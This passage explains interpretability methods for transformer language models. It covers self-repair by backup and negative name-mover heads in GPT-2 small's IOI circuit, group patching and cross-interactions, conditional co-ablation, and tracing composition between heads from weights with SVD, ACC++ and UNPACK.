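Compensation differed between models. With the core fully noised, one Gemma neuron restored 17% of the lost effect on true statements and 25% on false ones. The most prominent Llama neuron contributed less than 2% of the remaining effect on true statements, and its counterpart in Qwen still lowered the right verdict's score. Some of these directions supported the right verdict only at doses beyond −1, where the core neurons have values that the prompt pair does not produce.

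In the three models the researchers checked, the final LayerNorm divisor accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the most prominent compensating component. Rushing and Nanda attributed a larger share to LayerNorm. The two results are compatible because deleting an output tends to shrink the residual stream, while swapping in a value from another prompt doesn't necessarily do so. Freezing the divisor is still a necessary check for zero or mean ablation.

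The researchers selected directions whose output vectors strongly raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so these results, including the 52-to-16 split, may not hold for other components. They selected the directions before running any doses, so they did not pick them for fitting the law. The main experiments cover one task and one answer position. The law applies only to doses between +1 and −1, since responses level off outside that range.

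### Which IOI heads compensate

The paper also tested the law on the published IOI heads. It varied L9H6 and L9H9 together, using pairs of IOI sentences with the two names exchanged. Ten heads of the published circuit sit in later layers, where they can respond:

| Head | Published role | Gain | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
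| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No reliable gain |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No reliable gain |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, but L10H7 compensates the most. Its contribution changes by about 1.8 logits between the clean dose and full noising. The five backup heads that follow the law would together change by about 0.6 logits if their effects added. Most of the compensation in this experiment therefore comes from L10H7 no longer suppressing the name, rather than from backup heads starting to copy it.

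This plausibly explains L9H6's negative score. When L9H6 writes less of the right name, L10H7 has less to suppress, and the reduction in suppression can outweigh the loss of L9H6's direct contribution. However, the experiment varied both layer 9 name movers at once and used different corrupted prompts, so it doesn't show how much of L10H7's response is due to L9H6 alone.

The curved response of L11H10 shows how one compensator can obscure another's response. When the researchers varied L10H7 along with the two name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear, and the $R^2$ of the fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. L11H10 seems to receive much of the signal through L10H7, so its response to the name movers alone combines their direct effect with their effect through L10H7.

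Two more backup heads, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot react to the three name movers, because none of the name movers is in an earlier layer. Their outputs stay the same after the ablation, so they can matter more only through the final LayerNorm or a change in how later components respond to them. The same limit applies to the gain, which describes how $r$'s contribution to the outcome changes. That contribution can change even if $r$'s own output does not. In fact, one head in layer 8 acquired a significant gain when the researchers left the clean dose out of the fit, while two of the later heads lost theirs.

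### What a low score means under each account

If a backup switches on in response to the patch, a low noising score underrates what the component does in the intact model, because the score is measured after the backup has taken over. A small dose of the patch should then have nearly its full direct effect, and the outcome should recover abruptly once the backup responds. If a later component instead offsets a fixed share of the signal even in the intact model, the outcome should change roughly in proportion to the dose. The low score is then a fair measure of what the patched component adds after the later response. This compensator is part of the normal mechanism, so a circuit that omits it misstates how the model reaches its answer. If LayerNorm is the cause, freezing its divisor should raise the score.

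A high direct effect with a low total effect fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, the experimenter can first freeze the divisor, then pin the later components whose direct effects changed most, and finally repeat the patch at a few intermediate doses. Rushing and Nanda note that partial repair seldom hides a very important component, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing some of their score. The risk is greater for borderline components and for cases of overcompensation, such as L9H6.

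Researchers still disagree about whether true switches are common. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablation can activate a dormant backup. The dose experiments do not rule out a component that is insensitive to small changes in the intact model and responds only after a large one. Some earlier evidence favours gradual responses. When Rushing and Nanda added multiples of one GPT-2 medium head's output to that head's input, its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added.

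It is also unclear what a backup head responds to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and suppression by other heads gradually fell almost to zero, as we would expect if ablation removes an opposition that is normally present. When the experimenters removed only what the retrieval heads sent directly to selected later heads, suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not compensate. A direct response to the missing signal can explain the change in suppression in that model, but the backup heads must depend on a less direct route.

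## Patch components in groups

In the toy example, the joint effect of patching two components was larger than the sum of their separate effects when the components were redundant, and smaller when both were required. The same can happen in trained networks, so an experimenter has to patch all the components in a group at once to measure the group's effect.

### The cross-interaction of two components

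Write $E(A)$ for the noising effect of A, and $E(A,B)$ for the effect of noising A and B in the same run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the discrepancy with the cross-interaction:

$$\text{cross-interaction}(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

$E(A,B) - E(B)$ is the effect of noising A in a run where B is already corrupted, so the cross-interaction is also how much A's effect increases when B is corrupted. By symmetry, B's effect increases by the same amount when A is corrupted.

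The table applies this to the redundant and jointly required components of the toy example, and to a chain in which B copies A.

| Wiring | $E(A)$ | $E(B)$ | $E(A,B)$ | Cross-interaction | A's own interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, $Y = 2\max(A,B)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Jointly required, $Y = 2AB$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | +2 |
| Chain, $B = A$ and $Y = 2B$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

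In the first two rows, the last two columns are equal in size and opposite in sign because B is the whole rest of the model. A's interaction term is its effect when the rest of the model is clean minus its effect when the rest is corrupted. The cross-interaction is A's effect when B is corrupted minus its effect when B is clean. In the chain, B comes after A and recomputes when A changes, so B isn't part of the rest, and A's interaction term is zero. A trained network has many components besides A and B, so neither number determines the other.

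A negative cross-interaction can therefore arise either from a chain or from two inputs that a later component needs together. In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. The strongest interaction is −0.50, between L8H6 and L5H5. Their separate effects are 1.21 and 1.08, but noising both has an effect of only about 1.79, because L8H6's effect falls to 0.71 once L5H5 is noised. Path patching shows that the other three types of head feed the S-inhibition heads, so a chain is the natural explanation here.

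A positive cross-interaction is also ambiguous without the heads' separate effects. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have one, although these heads are not redundant. For example, L10H7 has a noising effect of −1.25 in the otherwise clean run and −0.62 once L8H6 is corrupted. Its effect rises because it does less harm.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clearer case of overlap in another GPT-2 small task. The model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 41. The outcome is the mean logit of the valid endings minus that of the others. Replacing the output of MLP1 with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01 lowers the outcome by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. MLP2 and MLP3 overlap in the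 same way. Replacing MLP0 together with any one of the three later layers lowers the outcome by less than the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect if those layers rely on MLP0.

### When heads restore more together than separately

A joint effect that exceeds the sum of the individual effects suggests that the components can replace each other if the experimenter noised them, but that they need each other if the experimenter denoised them. When denoising in the redundant toy case, restoring A or B alone already gives 2, and restoring both also gives 2, so the joint effect is less than the sum. In the jointly required case, restoring either one alone gives 0 and restoring both gives 2, so the joint effect exceeds the sum.

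Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, report a surplus of the second kind in Llama 2 7B. They studied how the model reassembles a word split into two pieces in its input. The model's state at the second piece ends up close to its usual state for the whole word when "poor" is split into "po" and "or", but stays far from it when "error" is split into "err" and "or". Using 6,409 pairs of words that share their second piece, they copied activations at that piece from successful runs into failed ones and measured how far the state in a late layer moved towards the successful word.

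Copying the output of head 27 in layer 1 closed 17% of the gap between the failed and successful runs. Copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but copying all three closed 39%, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum. Busigin and Pinter conclude that the heads act jointly. However, the three heads are in the same layer, so none of them reads another's output. The extra effect must come from later components that respond to the combined signal, or from the outcome measure, cosine similarity, which doesn't grow in proportion to the patched signal.

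### There are too many groups to test

With more than two components, pairs are no longer enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint noising effect of a set $S$ splits into the single effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members:

$$E(S) = \sum_{M \in S} E(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{cross-interaction}(T).$$

Three components have three pair terms and one three-way term. If any one of the three is enough to produce the full output, so that $Y = 2\max(A,B,C)$, noising one or two changes nothing, and noising all three lowers $Y$ by 2. All the single effects and pair terms are zero, so an experimenter who tests every pair would still dismiss all three components.

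GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Testing every pair on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about ten million runs, which is feasible for such a small model. But the heads form $2^{144}$ sets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to test. Experimenters can instead choose groups from prior knowledge, fix one group and test everything else against it, or sample groups.

### The circuit and the heads outside it

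Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit as one group and the other 118 heads as another. They patched each head with its value from a matched prompt with three unrelated names.

| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the heads outside it is −2.52. Noising the outside heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help in that case, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so they then push the model towards the wrong name.

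One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the heads outside the circuit slightly promote the name that occurs more often in the prompt, which mentions "John" twice and "Mary" once. The circuit would normally outweigh this effect, which would show once the circuit is removed.

The result complicates two common ways of reporting a circuit's importance. One is to divide the drop from removing the circuit by the drop from removing everything, which here would give 129%. The other is to report the contribution of the rest of the model, which has no single value because even its sign depends on whether the circuit is working. Wang and colleagues report a loss of 0.46 from ablating everything outside the circuit, but this isn't directly comparable with 1.44 because they replaced activations with averages instead of values from individual prompts.

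### Conditional co-ablation

An experimenter who already knows part of a circuit can use it to search for backups. Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. The known part is the primary set, which for IOI is the three name movers. The method then takes these steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of the whole vocabulary at the answer position.
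2. Ablate each remaining head on its own, and measure the size of the change in the output.
3. Ablate the primary set and record the new logits as a second reference.
4. Ablate each remaining head together with the primary set, and measure the size of the change from the second reference.
5. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

The size of a change is a weighted variance. If $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ the token's probability in the intact model, and $\bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$, then

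$$\text{size} = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2,$$

averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on it, just as it has no effect on the model's probabilities. For small changes, the size is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The measure doesn't need to know the right answer, but it also doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts.

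For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, the method takes 284 passes through the prompt set. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on a single GPU. A larger primary set doesn't require more passes, because the method removes the whole set at once. The change in a head's effect therefore includes the cross-interactions of every order between the head and the set, but the method doesn't separate them.

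Gong and colleagues give a simple reason for measuring in both states. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $b$ be the activation of a backup, with $Y = q + (1-q)b$. When $q = 1$, $Y$ is 1 for any $b$, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to it is zero, just as for a component that nothing reads. A score that uses only the backup's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component. When $q = 0$, $Y$ equals $b$.

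In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues replaced head outputs with zeros and measured these drops in the logit difference, which starts at 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight published backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Treating the two groups as two components gives a cross-interaction of $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$. Removing either group alone reduces the logit difference only a little, while removing both reduces it by about half.

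The backups only partly explain why removing the name movers has so little effect. Gong and colleagues found that the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal, while that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of the increase from the other heads is probably due to weaker suppression by the negative name movers.

### How well it finds the published backups

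The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution score from the intact model, a gradient estimate with the GradDrop correction. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect in step 4 gave 0.758, because that also picks up heads that matter whether or not the name movers are present. Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured, since the GradDrop estimate reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues used its change between the same two states.

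Two other measures from the intact model did about as well. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the indirect object from the last position gave 0.96. However, the first requires the same primary set, the second requires knowing what a name mover does, and neither measures a causal effect.

Gong and colleagues did not compare their method with denoising, which can also reveal a backup that noising misses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' published denoising ranks imply an AUC of about 0.86 for the same eight heads, although that study used different prompts and replacement values. Conditional co-ablation still does better, but its lead over a plain sweep in both directions is much smaller than its lead over the AUC of 0.665.

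A control experiment shows that the method depends on which heads the experimenter removes, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the output change, and depth in the network. When these sets were used as the primary set, the AUC was only 0.40.

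The analyst must therefore supply the right primary set, and the method doesn't help to find it. The method works better with an incomplete set than with one that includes unrelated heads. With only one of the three name movers, the AUC was still 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.74. The heads with the largest direct effects are a sensible starting set, since they write the answer and self-repair doesn't hide them.

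Even with a high AUC, only four of the eight published backups rank among the top eight heads. The other four heads in the top eight may still compensate, since the published list isn't exhaustive. To check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and pinned the top eight heads at their intact outputs so that they couldn't respond. The model then lost a further 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 when the eight published backups were pinned instead and 0.27 for random heads.

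The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of pinning to measure how much each head repairs when other primary sets, such as induction heads, are removed. The growth score had a positive rank correlation with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Outside the name mover case, the score is at best useful for choosing which heads to test further.

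### A disagreement over the backup heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how each backup head's effect changes when the name movers are removed. Their results seem to conflict with those of Gong and colleagues. Wang and colleagues described the first four heads in the table as behaving like name movers, so these heads are the most obvious candidates to replace them.

| Head | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers corrupted | Change |
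|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

Three of the four name-mover-like heads have about the same effect in both states. The largest gains come from L10H2, which attends equally to both names, and L11H2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model.

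One difference between the studies is that Gong and colleagues used zeros as replacement values, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a prompt with three other names. This probably isn't the main cause, because Gong and colleagues got AUCs between 0.96 and 0.97 with average, resampled and random replacements. However, they didn't reproduce the three-name setup, because their resampled values came from arbitrary positions in other IOI prompts.

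The outcome measures differ more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the signed change in the logit difference between the two names. Gong and colleagues measured the unsigned size of the change across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of that change lies in the direction that separates the two names, so a head can score high on growth while its effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John" stays the same.

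An AUC also depends only on the order of the heads. Most heads show no gain when the name movers are removed, so a head with a very small gain can still rank near the top. The gains of 0.02 for L10H1 and 0.01 for L9H0 are tiny, but both are statistically distinguishable from zero.

Gong and colleagues tried a third measure that does concern the two names. It measures how much a head's direct contribution to the logit difference grows, and it gave an AUC of 0.971. But a head's direct contribution can grow without its total effect growing, if later layers offset the increase. This measure is also close to the one Wang and colleagues used to label the backups, so it should agree with the labels.

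Those labels are part of the problem, because Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if its direct effect was above a cutoff after they removed the name movers, regardless of its effect before the removal. A head that always contributes modestly meets this criterion even if it doesn't take over for them. L10H10 and L10H1 look like weak name movers that work all the time, and L9H0 is in too early a layer to respond to the name movers.

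So the group result of Gong and colleagues and the single-head results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues can both be right: the eight heads together matter much more once the name movers are removed, but most of the change comes from a few of them. The dose experiments on the IOI heads partly support this, since L11H2 and L10H2 had the strongest response of the backup heads and L10H1 had no reliable one. However, L10H6 gains 0.10 here but had no reliable response in the dose experiments. Repeating conditional co-ablation with the signed logit difference and three-name replacements would be an easy way to test this reading.

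### Pin later components and average over sets

An experimenter can also stop the backup heads from responding, rather than removing them along with the primary heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take this idea from the philosophy of causation. In a variant of the earlier example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without her throw.

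In a network, this means noising a set of components while pinning some later ones. Without pinning, the name movers in the IOI circuit score 0.14 and their backups score 0.74, which would make the backups look like the main mechanism. Pinning raises the name movers' score to 1.16 and lowers the backups' score to 0.60.

Pinning a component helps only if that component reacts to the patch. In the redundant toy case, B has the value 1 whether or not A is corrupted, so pinning B changes nothing and A still scores zero. A and B show an effect only when both are noised together. Pinning can also remove an effect that matters. The S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers, so pinning the name movers would remove most of the S-inhibition heads' score.

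Since the experimenter rarely knows which components to pin or group, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over random choices of both. To score a component, they compare the average effect of sampled sets that contain it with that of sets of the same size that don't. Suppose A and B are redundant and C does nothing. Of the three possible pairs, only A and B together have an effect, of size 2. The pairs with A average 1 and the pair without it has an effect of 0, so A scores 1, and so does B. The pairs with C average 0 and the pair without it has an effect of 2, so C scores −2. The ranking is right, although C doesn't score zero.

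This takes many runs per component, so a learning procedure called JuntaLearner was developed for large models. It gives each head an adjustable score that controls how often the head enters a sampled set. At each step, it draws several sets, noises each one, and uses gradients to raise the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large to reveal effects that need several heads, then shrink to help separate the members. For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. Finally, the procedure ranks heads by the gradients it recorded along the way.

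The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while noising every head separately took 97 minutes. But on the study's two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching each head separately.

The gain in accuracy is modest. The table averages three measures over 15 combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits. The first is the loss from corrupting the circuit, as a share of the loss from corrupting all heads. The second is the performance that remains when only the circuit keeps its clean values. The third is the first measure minus the average damage to other tasks.

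| Ranking | Loss when corrupted | Performance alone | Task-specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Separate noising effects, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Separate noising effects, by magnitude | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, the learned ranking does about as well as ranking by separate noising effects. The second row looks better than it should because it uses the best of many settings, chosen after seeing the results. Keeping the sign of the separate effects matters more than learning over sets. Ranking by magnitude mixes heads that support the answer with heads that oppose it, and their effects partly cancel when both kinds are corrupted together.

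The experiments support sampling sets more than pinning. Training on shrinking sets did better than training on single heads in all three models. Pinning every eligible later head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and on Qwen3-1.7B it improved only the task-specific loss. None of the default settings uses pinning. Pinning is therefore better suited to testing a few suspected compensators than to searching a whole model.

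## Read from the weights what can use the activation

Patching can't reveal a consumer that stays inactive on both prompts, like the unopened gate in the toy example, but the weights can. Multiplying the matrices that write to the residual stream by those that read from it shows which later components could use an output, including on prompts nobody has run.

Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They are meaningful because what a head writes in layer 3 is still in the residual stream at layer 9 unless a component in between subtracts it.

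### How a written vector reaches a consumer

Suppose a component adds a vector $v$ to the stream at one position. Leaving biases and LayerNorm aside, a later head's attention score for query position $i$ and key position $k$ is

$$s_{ik} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

which GPT-2 small divides by 8 before the softmax. Replacing $x_i$ with $x_i + v$ changes the score by $v^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, and replacing $x_k$ with $x_k + v$ changes it by $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v$. The table lists these two entry points and the other three. Here $w$ is the vector of a neuron's input weights, and $u$ and $\sigma$ are the answer direction and the LayerNorm divisor from the formula for direct effects.

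| Entry point | Change caused by $v$ | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Query of a later head | $v^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$ in the attention score | The keys at all positions the head can attend to |
| Key of a later head | $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v$ in the attention score | The query, and the competing keys |
| Value of a later head | $A_{ik} W_{OV}\, v$ in the head's output | The attention weight |
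| MLP neuron | $w \cdot v$ in the neuron's input | The rest of the neuron's input |
| Unembedding | $u \cdot v / \sigma$ in the logit difference | The divisor |

If the writer is itself an attention head, then $v = W_{OV}^{(1)} y$, where $y$ is the attention-weighted sum of the stream vectors it reads. Substituting this into the first three rows gives one matrix product for each way the second head can use the first:

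- query composition: $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}$
- key composition: $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$
- value composition: $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$

In value composition, the two heads act like a single virtual head that moves information in two steps. Query and key composition instead change where the second head attends.

### The composition score and its baseline

To summarise such a product in one number, Elhage and colleagues divide its norm by the norms of its factors:

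$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\lVert M\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}.$$

$M$ is $W_{QK}^{(2)\top}$, $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ or $W_{OV}^{(2)}$, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

In the simplest case, the writer has one output direction, the reader has one input direction, and the score is the size of their overlap. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the writer writes along (1, 0). A reader with input direction (0, 1) has an overlap of 0, and one with input direction (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8. If the writer outputs (5, 0), the second reader receives 4. The first reader receives nothing from this writer on any prompt, because the writer never writes along (0, 1).

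Whether an overlap of 0.8 is large depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a plane have a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, so 0.8 is barely above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so 0.8 would be very strong evidence of a connection. The same baseline applies to matrices that are randomly oriented relative to each other, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. In their two-layer model, most pairs of heads scored well below this baseline.

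"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first published an incorrect diagram because a bug reordered the matrices in the product. Some reorderings change a product's norm but not its eigenvalues. The faulty diagram showed only one first-layer head feeding the induction heads, while the corrected one showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

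The baseline also matters for the unread component in the toy example. In a trained network, an output's overlap with later components' input weights is rarely exactly zero. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, for example, has 3,072 neurons reading from 768 dimensions, so almost any vector overlaps somewhat with many of them. An experimenter can show that no later component reads an output much more strongly than chance, but can't rule out that some read it weakly.

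A norm has no sign, so a consumer that amplifies a signal and one that erases it can have the same score. They differ in what they write back. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which suggests that they remove what they read. Such neurons are a plausible explanation when a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect.

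### Why the raw score misses narrow channels

An attention head in GPT-2 small writes in at most 64 directions. Suppose one head writes equally strongly in 64 directions and a later head reads equally strongly from 64. If they share one direction and the rest are random, their score is about 0.039, compared with 0.036 if all the directions are random. So a perfect one-dimensional connection barely changes the score. Trained matrices aren't random, and their other overlaps can easily hide a difference this small.

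The singular value decomposition separates the directions. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms,

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, p_k\, q_k^{\top},$$

where each term reads along one direction $q_k$, scales the result by $s_k$ and writes it along another direction $p_k$. The $q_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $p_k$. In the example, scoring each term of the first head separately against the second head gives 0.125 for the shared direction and about 0.036 for the others.

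In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried this on connections in the IOI circuit that path patching had already established. When they scored whole matrices, heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. When they scored the terms separately, one of the 64 terms of the S-inhibition head L8H6 scored five standard deviations above the average term for its connection to the queries of the name mover L9H9. The other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. Two terms of the duplicate-token head L3H0 also scored unusually high for their connection to the values of L7H9.

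The method failed for key composition, as no term stood out between the previous-token head L4H11 and the keys of the induction head L5H5. This connection may use many directions at once, or run partly through the MLP between the two heads, which a product of the heads' weights leaves out.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted one term at a time from an S-inhibition head's weights and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the highest-scoring term generally reduced this preference by 7% to 14%, but made little difference for L7H3. Keeping only the highest-scoring term in each of the four heads lowered the preference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the term with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. A head's strongest output is therefore not necessarily the one a given downstream component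 uses.

In another test, they replaced the whole output of an S-inhibition head with a multiple of its channel direction. For L8H10, the sign of the multiple determined whether L9H9 avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which was the right answer. Control heads and other directions had no such effect. The L8H10 result matches the position signal that Wang and colleagues found by patching. Patching only the channel directions between matched prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and switched the answer in 35% of cases.

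The same directions also mattered on a different task, in which GPT-2 small reads a list of objects and names the one missing from a second list. Setting three of these directions according to the position of the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three objects. Because the intervention used the right answer to choose the values, it shows that the name mover reads these directions on lists too, but not that the model normally sets them well.

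In all of these experiments, the researchers used a known circuit to choose which pairs of heads to examine. They report preliminary success in recovering most of the IOI circuit from the weights alone, but that search also started from a known channel.

### Tracing a head's attention on one prompt

A composition score is fixed, while the directions a head uses can vary with its input. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore combine the weights with activations from a single run. They decompose the query-key matrix, so that the attention score becomes a sum of up to 64 terms:

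$$s_{ik} = \sum_m (x_i \cdot p_m)\, s_m\, (q_m \cdot x_k).$$

The method discards as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four sum to −0.5 and are discarded. The remaining 6 and 3 sum to 9, close to the full score of 8.5. In GPT-2 small, typically at most 20 terms remained, and often only two or three.

Next, they project the outputs of all earlier heads onto the surviving directions to see which heads raised the score. They left out the MLPs and applied this to 256 IOI prompts, wherever a head put more than half of its attention on a single token other than the first. The traces generally led back to heads with a known function in the circuit, and Franco and Crovella report that the connections they found generally had a causal effect on the task.

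Attention weights depend on the differences between positions' scores, so tracing a single score can be misleading. A signal that adds 2 to every position's score changes no attention weight, but it would look important in a trace of any one score. A signal can also increase attention to "Mary" only by lowering the score of "John", and a trace of Mary's score would miss it.

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed from this line of work, addresses the problem by measuring the attention weight after the softmax. It works as follows:

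1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight between them.
2. Split the stream at one of the two positions into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction of the head's query-key matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the attention weight.
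5. Remove them from the top, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.
6. Repeat for the heads that supplied the removed signals.

The trace starts from the components with a direct effect on the answer. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it contained on average 85 nodes and 154 connections. An earlier version, ACC, which used a linear approximation to the softmax, averaged 205 nodes and 639 connections. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Most connections used a single singular direction.

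Removing these signals lowers the attention weight by construction, because the procedure continues until it does, so the independent evidence comes from other checks. The traces overlapped strongly with circuits from patching. Ablating some of the signals in the running model also often changed its IOI performance, even though the altered stream stayed almost parallel to the original (cosine similarity close to 0.99). Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small's traces depend on which name comes first, a difference that averaging over prompts would hide.

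Both methods explain where a head attends but not what it copies, so a complete account of a circuit also needs the output-value matrices.

### Hold the attention weights fixed

Another compromise between reading weights and patching is to fix every attention weight at its value on one prompt. In a model without MLPs or LayerNorm, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, and each path through the values contributes separately to the output (Elhage et al.). *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) extends the idea to MLPs with a method called UNPACK, which treats both kinds of layer as selecting from a set of vectors. A head selects positions through its attention weights, and an MLP selects its neurons' output vectors through their activations. UNPACK keeps these selections fixed and calculates how much each earlier component contributed to the selections.

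For a later head, the interaction score is the standard deviation, across positions, of what the earlier component adds to the attention scores. If there are three positions and the component adds 2 at each, the score is 0, because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the softmax output. If it adds 3 at one position and nothing at the other two, the score is 1.4. For an MLP, the interaction score is the length of the vector of the earlier component's contributions to the neurons' inputs.

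Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared these scores with knockouts in Pythia models. They added up each component's scores over all later heads or MLPs on 1,000 sentences. Then they subtracted the component's output from the input of either all later attention layers or all later MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted other text. The table gives the average rank correlation within a layer between the summed scores and the damage to prediction.

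| Model | Knockouts | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Comparing components within a layer is the stricter test, because they all have the same later consumers. But the researchers tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would. Each knockout also cut a component off from a class of consumers, so the test is stronger evidence for the totals than for any single connection.

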